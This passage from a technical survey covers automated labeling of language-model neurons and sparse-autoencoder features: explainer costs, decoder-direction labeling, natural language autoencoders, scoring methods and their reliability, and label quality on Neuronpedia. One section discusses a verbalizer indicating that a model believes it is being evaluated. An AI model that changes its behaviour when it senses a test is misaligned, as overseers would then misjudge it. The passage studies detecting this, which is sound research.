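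The best candidate's average score rose with the number of candidates along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match its fine-tuned score with 50. The final 8B explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini used to train it, so training made up for its smaller size on this task.

They also compared the labels with those of a human expert, one of the paper's authors, on 100 neurons. The machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert spent six hours, about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and could revise each label after seeing its score. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk on this work, Steinhardt calls the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality".

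The comparison favors the machine in two ways. The machine had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert averaged three. The simulator was also trained on labels written by a similar explainer, so it may have been better at interpreting the machine's style. When Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained on such labels, the gap narrowed to 0.38 for the machine against 0.34 for the expert, and the machine led on 65 neurons instead of 75. The size of the lead therefore depends a good deal on which simulator does the scoring. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can pick up patterns that mean nothing to a person, and then give higher scores to labels that people find less clear.

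For labels of this quality, writing the candidates cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174. That covered 458,752 neurons, at $0.046 per neuron. Each neuron got two labels, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations, so a million labels would cost about $23,000. A single unscored label from Llama 70B costs a fortieth as much as one of these labels.

Here writing the candidates cost three times as much as scoring them, whereas scoring cost more in the earlier tables. The difference comes from the trained simulator, which scored each candidate on 25 passages for about $230 per million candidates. Simulation with Llama 70B on as many passages would cost about $9,000 per million at the prices given by Paulo and colleagues. One figure is for rented processors and the other for a commercial service, so the ratio is rough, but a specialized scorer clearly saves a lot.

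These results are for neurons, and mostly for their strongest activations. Choi and colleagues say the same method would work for SAE features but did not try it. SAE features are usually easier to label than neurons, so training an explainer may help less.

### Reading the label off the decoder direction

The explainers described so far all read example passages. *SAEVerbalizer*, the method by Meng and colleagues, uses only the feature's decoder direction, so it doesn't have to collect and read examples for every new dictionary.

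It works by changing a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt, which ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, the program adds the feature's direction to the vectors of the last four tokens:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original vector at one of the four positions, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the original vectors. The factor $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of that average length. The model then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. Meng and colleagues train only the parts of the model after the chosen layer, so training doesn't change the vector space in which the directions have their meaning.

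Training required features with trustworthy labels, which were hard to find. In a manual inspection of 200 random features from a Gemma 3 27B dictionary on Neuronpedia, 155 (77.5%) had no clear pattern even across the passages that activated them most strongly. Of the other 45, the published label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

This figure comes from one layer of one model, judged by people who wanted to show that filtering was necessary, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's check of a smaller dictionary gave a much better result. Still, if the figure is even roughly right for large dictionaries, most of the money spent on labeling one goes to features that no explainer could label well. At 11.5%, each accurate label costs nearly nine times the nominal price per label. A larger explainer could help with the 22 features that had a pattern but a wrong label, but not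 with the 155 that had no pattern.

Meng and colleagues filtered pairs of features and labels with another language model, then trained on up to 48,000 of them. They measured how often a judge model judged the new label to agree with the one on Neuronpedia. Before this training, the 27B model's labels agreed for 1.6% of the test features. Agreement rose to 36.4% with 1,500 training pairs and to 52.3% with 48,000. It was 80.5% on a set of 200 features with especially clear patterns, from the low-numbered part of the dictionary. Without further training, the model reached 64.4% agreement on a smaller dictionary for the same layer.

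Model size mattered more here than it did for explainers that read passages. At the earliest layer tested, with 12,000 training pairs per model, agreement was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B model and 48.1% for the 27B model. But each model labeled its own features, so the smaller models may have had features that were harder to label.

Meng and colleagues also trained a simple map that carries directions from a small model into the 27B model, and had the 27B model label them. Agreement rose only from 17.6% to 18.2% for the 1B model's features, and fell from 37.6% to 32.8% for the 4B model's. The map may lose some information, but the result suggests that much of the difference between the 1B and 27B models comes from the features or their directions rather than the labeler's ability.

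The agreement measure is also lenient. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly and directly associated with it, so the too-broad labels described in earlier sections would count as agreeing. The test sets contain only features that passed the filter, which excludes the kind that made up most of the hand-checked sample. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between runs.

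A label that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", and the strongest activations were all on that word. For another feature, the trained model identified the prefix "gu-", as in "guarana" and "gucci". These are selected examples, but they show that a decoder direction can carry details that an explainer reading passages misses.

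A harder problem is that the model always produces a label. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a feature labeled "lessons learned", they got "lesson plan". In a standard SAE, a reversed direction need not mean anything, yet the new label is as fluent as the original. Someone using the method could not tell from the label that a feature has no clear meaning.

### Labeling on demand

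Most features in a large dictionary will never be looked at, so another way to save money is to label a feature only when somebody opens its page. Neuronpedia already allows this. One feature of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", which a bot requested from GPT-4o mini. The page shows no scores for that label, and a visitor can generate a new one with a button next to it, which is set to use Claude Haiku 4.5.

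It can be far cheaper to label only the features someone needs than a whole dictionary. Labeling the 300 or fewer features active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about 17 cents at the Llama 70B rate, or about $4 with detection and fuzzing scores. Labeling all of the largest dictionary would cost $6,800 without scores. Someone who needs labels for only 300 features could therefore afford a much better explainer.

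But labels on demand only help people who have already found the feature another way, such as ranking features by their activation on a chosen text. Searching label text can't find an unlabeled feature. The passages must also be collected in advance, and a better explainer can't make up for missing ones. For the Llama feature, Neuronpedia draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, less than a third of the 10 million that EleutherAI recommends.

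Labeling on demand can also give one feature labels from several models. On Neuronpedia, one feature of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "databases and data collection", by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A visitor later requested another label from o4-mini, and that one describes sentences that list what a resource contains, with verbs like "includes" and "contains". The first label names a topic, while the second describes a way of writing. A recipe that lists its ingredients would be a simple test because it fits only the second label. The two labels came from different prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to the explainer alone.

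### Descriptions without a dictionary

A natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026, turns an activation directly into English without a dictionary. Neuronpedia now lists it among its tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works and argues that people expect too much of it.

The system consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short fragments about it. The reconstructor reads only these fragments and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is close to $\mathbf{h}$. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

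$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. For three Claude models the figure was between about 0.6 and 0.8, each time at a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

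This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. Anthropic keeps it readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, then penalizing it for drifting from that style. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify the right activation without being a correct account of what the activation does.

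Their main example is a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's verbalizer sometimes generates descriptions in which the model believes it is being evaluated, and the measure built on these descriptions changes as expected when researchers make the prompts more realistic. But tests also tend to have artificial wording and a typical format. An activation that tracks only the format would respond to the same changes, and the reconstructor could recover that activation just as well from a sentence about the model's beliefs.

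Anthropic's researchers tested some descriptions by editing them and changing the model's activations to match. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text included the word "rabbit". The researchers changed it to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

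Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect an activation to the model's behavior, but argue that the experiments don't show whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward some output. That seems right, although the distinction matters less for "mouse" than for a claim about what a model believes. The faulty training data could be checked directly, without relying on the description that led to it. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions instead of trusting single claims, and confirms its findings with other methods.

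Much the same objection applies to labels for SAE features, because a label can predict where a feature fires by describing something that merely tends to occur with it. But a feature stays the same from one text to the next, so its label can be tested carefully once and the result reused. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for every activation, and each description would need its own test.

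## How labels are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Researchers score labels with tests that require different predictions from the scorer, so a label can pass one test and fail another. Paulo and colleagues report a label that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

### Five ways to score a label

Simulation, the method from the 2023 work on neurons, requires the most detailed predictions. The scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Researchers mostly run simulation on passages where the feature is active, so a label that also fits plenty of other text is barely penalized. Good labels can also score low. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on parts of web addresses, and its label, which describes links that contain query parameters, seems right. It scored only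 0.19 because the scorer had to guess which parts of each address activate the feature.

In detection scoring, the scorer sees five shuffled passages at a time and predicts, with a 1 or 0 for each, whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. A label can therefore score well if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong tokens.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens, since the scorer has to tell correct marks from wrong ones. The label about web addresses scored 0.97, probably because the wrong marks fell on text outside any link. But fuzzing can give a high score to a label that is vague about context. The label that scored 0.90 with marks and 0.43 without them was about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", for a feature that fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". When "is" was marked, the scorer could match it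 to the label. Without the marks, it couldn't tell which passages activate the feature, since verbs of this kind are common.

The embedding score is the probability that a small text-embedding model places a randomly chosen activating passage closer to the label than a randomly chosen non-activating one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC). It works better for labels about topics than for labels about grammar, because a sentence can contain a conjunction without being about conjunctions, as when a sentence about potato bread begins with "Plus". A feature that fires on the word "plus" had a label about logical operators and conjunctions, which scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding.

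Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model reads a passage $x$ after the label $z$, and again after the placeholder $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences." The program then computes how much more probable the label makes the passage:

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

If the label is good, $v(x)$ should be higher for activating passages, and the score is again an AUROC. A correct label can score poorly if it barely helps the model predict the words in a passage, as with a label like "contains a comma".

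All five methods test when a feature is active. Intervention scoring, which tests what a feature does to the model's output, belongs with steering.

### One detection score by hand

The example below uses the feature that responds to words about going back, whose label begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The ten passages and the scorer's answers are invented.

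| Passage | Feature active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| she drove back to the farm | yes | yes |
| the army retreated at dawn | yes | yes |
| he returned the library books | yes | yes |
| a relapse after two good years | yes | no |
| a recurrence of the old fault | yes | no |
| prices fell by a fifth | no | yes |
| two cups of plain flour | no | no |
| the baritone's second album | no | no |
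| all rights reserved, 2014 | no | no |
| is the parking free? | no | no |

Seven of the ten answers are correct, so the detection score is 0.7. The scorer missed the relapse and the recurrence because the label mentions verbs and prepositions, but these are nouns. It wrongly counted the falling prices as a match because the label covers movement in any direction. The recall is 3 out of 5, and the precision is 3 out of 4.

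### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues used 700 passages in total for the human ratings of their 81 labels. The four-point scale ranged from labels unrelated to the text up to labels that describe which tokens are active. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and these ratings, which is 1 if both put the labels in the same order. The last two columns give correlations between the scores themselves, on 800 labels.

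| Score | With human ratings | With detection | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | – | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

With only 81 labels, each correlation with human ratings could easily be off by 0.1, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the gap between them and the other two is probably real. Fuzzing may have an advantage because the top of the rating scale is about tokens, which fuzzing tests.

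Raters judged whether a label fit the passage they were shown, and the rating scale had no penalty for labels that also fit a lot of other text. A score's agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that it detects labels that are too broad.

Fuzzing and detection scores correlate at 0.73, but the two methods fail in different ways, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. If a label scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection, it probably names the right tokens but leaves out the context the feature needs to activate.

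### Why random negatives flatter broad labels

In the worked example, four of the five non-activating passages had nothing to do with movement, so the scorer easily ruled them out. Suppose we replace those four with "she climbed the ladder", "they entered the church", "the river flows south" and "he ran toward the gate". The feature is still inactive on all four, but each describes movement, so a scorer that follows the label predicts that the feature is active on every one. Three of the ten answers are then correct, and the score falls from 0.7 to 0.3, although the label and the feature have not changed.

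Paulo and colleagues chose their non-activating passages at random, and acknowledge the problem. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage rarely comes close to activating one. If a feature fires on a word only in certain contexts, random passages can't show this because they seldom contain the word. The label "the word stop" would therefore get a nearly perfect detection score for the neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

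One remedy they suggest is to test a label with passages that activate features with similar decoder directions but don't activate the feature being tested. Such passages are called hard negatives. For a "don't stop" feature, they might include sentences with "won't stop" or "stop sign". According to Paulo and colleagues, earlier work found that a significant fraction of labels can't distinguish a feature from its close neighbors. Scores with hard negatives are difficult to compare between dictionaries, though, because features in a larger dictionary probably have closer neighbors, which makes the test harder.

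Detection scores also make labels look better than they are, because the test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. If a scorer using a label classifies 90% of each kind correctly, the detection score is 0.90. Now suppose the feature is active in one passage in a thousand. Out of a million passages, 1,000 activate the feature, and the scorer picks out 900 of them. It also wrongly picks out 10% of the other 999,000, or 99,900 passages. Fewer than one in a hundred of the passages it picks out therefore activate the feature. The label is still useful for telling the two kinds apart, but a detection score of 0.90 does not mean that the feature is active on 90% of the text that fits the label.

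### Text that should activate the feature but does not

A label can also look too broad because the feature is unreliable. If a feature for harmful requests fires on some harmful requests but not on others just like them, no short label will predict it well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for this that needs no label. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

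They applied the test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but a high label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. Features in the last group stay inactive on at least four out of five new passages of the right kind. The correlation between sensitivity and the label score was only 0.24.

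Tian and colleagues checked whether the new passages were bad imitations by having people judge some that had failed to activate their feature. The judges, who weren't told where the passages came from, rated 79% of these failed passages "indistinguishable" from the original examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features, at least for the well-labeled ones used in this check.

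Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity rewards using only the algebra feature on algebra texts. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on those texts, even though its label covers them. Larger dictionaries have more specialized features, so we would expect this to happen more often in them. Average sensitivity did fall, from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

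These averages cover the easier features. Tian and colleagues left out any feature that had fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens or that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature dictionary. When they added automatic labels to the prompt, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general.

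Rare features score worse when tested on paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep a fixed number of features active per token, then measured sensitivity by checking whether features active on a text stayed active when it was reworded. Among features active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number allowed per token rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Huang and colleagues explain that many rare features barely make it into the active set, so a small change in wording can push them out. Some of these features may be working correctly, since a feature that responds to a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word.

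The two studies disagree about how sensitivity changes with the number of active features. Tian and colleagues found that it rose slightly with this number in the Gemma dictionaries, while Huang and colleagues found that it clearly fell among rare features. The studies used different types of SAE, and Tian and colleagues used much larger dictionaries and newly written passages instead of paraphrases. These differences could explain the conflict.

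### Repeating the test

If another team scored the same features, would it get the same results? To find out, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash wrote the labels from ten passages per feature and also did the scoring, with ten activating and ten random passages for detection. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

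- the source of the text (two collections of web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 on which the feature was most active, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

The labels were scored by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages that express the label's concept are also the ones on which the feature is most active.

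To measure agreement they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in scores into differences between features and differences between repeated scores for the same feature:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time. It is about 0 if repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features, and estimates can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

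| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Switching between two similar explainers affects a feature's detection score much less than drawing a different set of ten passages. An ICC of 0.18 means that only 18% of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. This instability doesn't show in the mean detection score, which stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia for all five draws.

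The effect is clearest when someone picks the ten best-scoring features. On Pythia, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. From the published overlap ratios, I calculate that the top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity shared less than one feature from one draw to another, and the lists for fuzzing shared about two. When only the wording of the label changed, the detection lists shared about nine.

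A feature's score can vary widely even when its label stays the same. For one Pythia feature, three of five draws produced the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Comparing the labels would not have revealed this variation, so van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring from new random draws.

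Very different labels can also get similar scores. For one Apertus feature, the explainer wrote a label about headings and titles from one collection of web text, physical properties from another, the attribution of statements from Wikipedia, and assembly language from code. All four labels scored 0.60 or 0.65 on detection and at least 0.68 on simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues present this as a case of stable scores, but it is hardly reassuring, since at most one of the labels can be a good general description of the feature.

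Some of the instability comes from how few passages the test uses. With ten of each kind, one changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation between features was 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical feature was about one answer away from the average. Averaging detection scores over more draws would help, but by the standard formula for repeated measurements, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 14 independent draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Paulo and colleagues use 200 passages per feature instead of 20, so their scores should be steadier, but they did not measure this.

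The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws, and in nearly the same way for both models. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 over all Pythia features, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If the program had drawn passages independently for each feature, the differences between draws would mostly average out over so many features, and two unrelated models would not show the same pattern. Perhaps each draw took the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 passages. A shift that affects all features alike lowers this version of the ICC, so the ICC values for simulation may be too low. However, such a shift would not change which features were in the top ten, and those lists also barely overlapped between draws.

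In Van der Ben and colleagues' variance table, the type of SAE explained at most 3% of the variation in any score, except for detection on Apertus, where it explained 15%. The text source and the random draw usually explained far more. The paper's prose gives somewhat different percentages, but of the same order of magnitude. A small difference between two SAEs in two different papers could therefore easily come from the passages each team used.

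### Is fuzzing the best score or the worst?

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, but van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every change they tried. Both results can be true only if the tests or their conditions differed. A measure's correlation with another measure is at most the square root of its own reliability, so a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings implies a reliability of at least $0.69^2 \approx 0.48$ for those 81 labels. (The rule is only approximate for rank correlations.) In the later study, the reliability estimates (ICCs) for fuzzing range from 0.02 to 0.35.

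The most likely explanation is that fuzzing barely worked in the later study. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, compared with a median of 0.76 for Paulo and colleagues. If the scorer does little better than chance on every feature, most of the differences between features' scores are noise, and the ICC has to be low. The two studies used different models, SAEs, scorers and numbers of passages, and we can't tell which of these mattered. Even so, fuzzing was the only score whose top-ten lists overlapped across draws clearly more than expected by chance on both models.

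The negative finding about fuzzing therefore applies to small tests with scores near chance, not to a fuzzing score of 0.9 based on 200 passages. It also shows that a test that is too weak gives unreliable scores even when it uses the method that agrees best with humans.

### Training the SAE again

Even a perfectly repeatable score would apply only to one dictionary. If researchers train a second SAE on the same model and data from a different random start, many of the first SAE's features have no counterpart in the second. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much worse the model predicts text when each is set to zero, and found that the features that seem most important by this measure are especially likely to lack a counterpart. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another training run, compared with about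 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a few extremely large values in the model's activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but the share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. A label may accurately describe a feature that doesn't recur and get a good score, but a second team with its own SAE could fail to find that feature.

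### Scores for random networks

As a control, Paulo and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with one whose weights were random. The labels then scored 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, hardly better than random labels. This suggests that the scores reflect something that comes from training the SAE.

Two other studies use tougher controls that still involve some training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trains SAEs on language models with random weights and finds that the metrics do not separate these models from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) leaves parts of the SAE random, and these SAEs also score well.

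A language model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it reads, so an SAE trained on them can easily end up with a feature that fires on the word "cat". The label "the word cat" is then true, and its high score is correct. Random parts in the SAE need not lower the scores either. All five scores in this section depend only on when a feature is active, not on its decoder direction, so an SAE could have meaningless decoder directions and still get excellent label scores.

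These results don't show that the labels are wrong, since a label can correctly describe a feature that the model never learned. But people usually read labels to find out about the model, so the results still matter. Some features, however, go beyond anything a random network could plausibly produce. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelling in code but not in English prose, which is hard to explain by word identity alone. Paulo and colleagues also found that intervention scores separate trained SAEs from random ones. An average detection score for a whole dictionary can't make these distinctions, because "the word cat" counts as much toward it as "errors in code".

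## Public feature browsers and searching by label

Many people who use feature labels get them from Neuronpedia, a free website where researchers publish dictionaries and anyone can look up a feature. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Neuronpedia lists 40 models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors. The site doesn't give a total for labels, but "many" features have an automatic one, according to *SAE Features*, a guide in its documentation. Besides SAE features, the site includes 8.6 million neurons in ten models, with labels from community researchers, according to its *Introduction*.

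Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, released the site's code and four terabytes of data. Smaller browsers include a dashboard that EleutherAI built to show its own labels next to their scores.

### One feature's page

Feature 471 comes from an SAE that the researcher Joseph Bloom trained on layer 6 of Gemma 2B, a model from Google's first Gemma series. Neuronpedia shows five labels for it:

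| Label | Explainer | Prompt designed for |
|---|---|---|
| "terms and phrases related to credit ratings and financial assessments by agencies" | GPT-4o | neurons |
| "financial terms related to credit ratings" | GPT-4o mini | neurons |
| "attends to financial or ratings-related organizations from their corresponding ratings or outlooks" | GPT-4o | attention heads |
| "attends to the presence of sovereign credit ratings in the text" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | attention heads |
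| "financial terms and stock market information" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | neurons |

A bot requested the last label and a user requested the other four. The labels are broadly similar, and they fit one of the feature's strongest examples, in which the agency Standard & Poor's affirms India's rating. But two of them include the phrase "attends to", which describes what attention heads do, and nobody tested whether it applies here. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. This SAE only reads the vectors that come out of layer 6, so the explainer had no evidence about attention, and the phrase presumably came from its prompt.

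A feature page shows examples, plots of the activations, and the activation density below the labels. The density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Feature 471 has a density of 0.11%, or about one token in 900. The density can reveal a bad label. Feature 1191, from layer 0 of the same model, is labeled "financial terms and references", but Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2B · 0-RES-JB · 1191* lists it as active on 2.265% of tokens, or about one in 44. Financial terms are unlikely to be that common in ordinary web text, so the feature probably responds to something much broader.

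The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes. For feature 471 these include "bandung", "jawa", "jaya" and "Keny", which look like pieces of Asian and African place names. Feature 1191 also promotes "bandung" and "jaya", along with "swarovski" and "ecru", so these tokens probably rank highly for many features because of some quirk of the vocabulary. They are therefore weak evidence that feature 471 prepares the model to name a country whose debt has a credit rating.

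Visitors can also type in their own text to see whether it activates the feature, or use the feature to steer the model. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, the site's launch post, calls live testing crucial because the strongest examples can be misleading. For feature 471, one could try a sentence about a credit card, which involves credit but not ratings.

### Finding a feature by its label or its activity

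Label search returns the features whose labels are closest in meaning to a query. It doesn't run the model, so it can search a whole dictionary for a concept without an example text. But it only works as well as the labels do. A search for "television" would miss Parkhamchuk and Payne's television feature, which Delphi had labeled with the preposition "on", as well as any television feature without a label.

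Activation ranking starts from a passage instead. The site runs the passage through the model and the SAE and lists the active features, highest activation first. If a user selects particular tokens, the site sorts the features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. The user can also restrict the results to certain layers. Neuronpedia's demonstration uses a sentence about Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. When the two words of the title are selected, the top result is a feature that activates on "Great".

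The main weakness of activation ranking, as the Dickens example shows, is that the passage contains much more than the concept one has in mind. Someone looking for a feature about Victorian novels gets one for a common adjective. Features with generally large activations can also rank above more specific ones. An unreliable feature, like some in the tests by Tian and colleagues, may not activate on the passage even though its label is correct.

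Activation ranking finds features without using their labels, but people still read the labels to decide which results to keep. The feature wrongly labeled "on" could rank first for a passage about television, even though a label search would have missed it. Most readers would still take it for a feature about prepositions and move on.

A wrong label can also bring up a feature in searches where it doesn't belong. For a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows a GPT-4o mini label about "stock market and financial data related to biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies". A user later requested a second label from Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote "stock ticker symbols and stock exchange abbreviations in parentheses". If the newer label is right, the older one probably described the companies in a few examples, and the feature would be an irrelevant result in a search for biotechnology.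 One could test this by checking whether the feature also activates on a car maker's ticker symbol in parentheses.

### Who wrote the labels

A line below each label on Neuronpedia names the explainer and the prompt. The table's entries come from individual feature pages in four releases, so other features in the same release may differ. The last column gives the amount of text from which the site takes its examples.

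| Release | Explainer | Prompt | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAEs for Gemma 2B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | oai_token-act-pair | 3.1 million tokens |
| Gemma Scope | GPT-4o mini | oai_token-act-pair | 3.1 million tokens |
| Llama Scope, by a team at Fudan University | GPT-4o mini | oai_token-act-pair | 3.1 million tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | np_acts-logits-general | 122 million tokens |

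Neuronpedia also hosts Alibaba's Qwen Scope and an SAE from the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B. The home page doesn't list an explainer for these or any other release, so users have to check the line below each label.

The larger text sample for Gemma Scope 2 provides more examples of rare features. Neuronpedia lists one feature in the 27B model with a density of 0.000%, which after rounding means it activated fewer than about 600 times in 122 million tokens. A feature this rare would activate at most about 16 times in 3.1 million tokens, too few to fill the 40 passages that Delphi's explainer reads.

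The older prompt, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons, and different explainer models can disagree when they use it. For feature 3553 of Bloom's layer 6 SAE, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote something similar but longer. GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations". The example shown with all three labels is part of a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, and none of the labels fits it well.

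A newer label isn't necessarily better. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one feature in a GPT-2 dictionary a strange label about AAA or AA ratings in finance and exclamations after descriptions of violence. GPT-4o mini's label, also on Neuronpedia, is tidier: "references to credit ratings and classification systems". But this SAE's inputs are GPT-2's vectors before the first layer, where each vector depends only on the token and its position, so the feature can't detect whether a text is about finance. It may respond to a run of capital A's, which could occur in a rating or a scream. Only the older label hints at this, by including exclamations as well as ratings.

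*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduces a new prompt because the old one did badly on features that are mainly about what comes next. The old prompt labeled one such feature "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. In every example, the token after the feature's strongest activation was "8". The new prompt lists these following tokens separately, along with the promoted tokens, and the explainer's label became "say 8". For another feature, the old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. Its promoted tokens were all cities, and with these in the prompt, the explainer labeled it "cities".

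Lin warns that the new prompt may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, though he had not found an example. He used it to relabel layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. (A transcoder resembles an SAE, but is trained to predict the output of part of the model from that part's input.) The "say 8" label describes a feature's output and "citation numbers" describes its input, so a search over labels from both prompts mixes descriptions of outputs and inputs.

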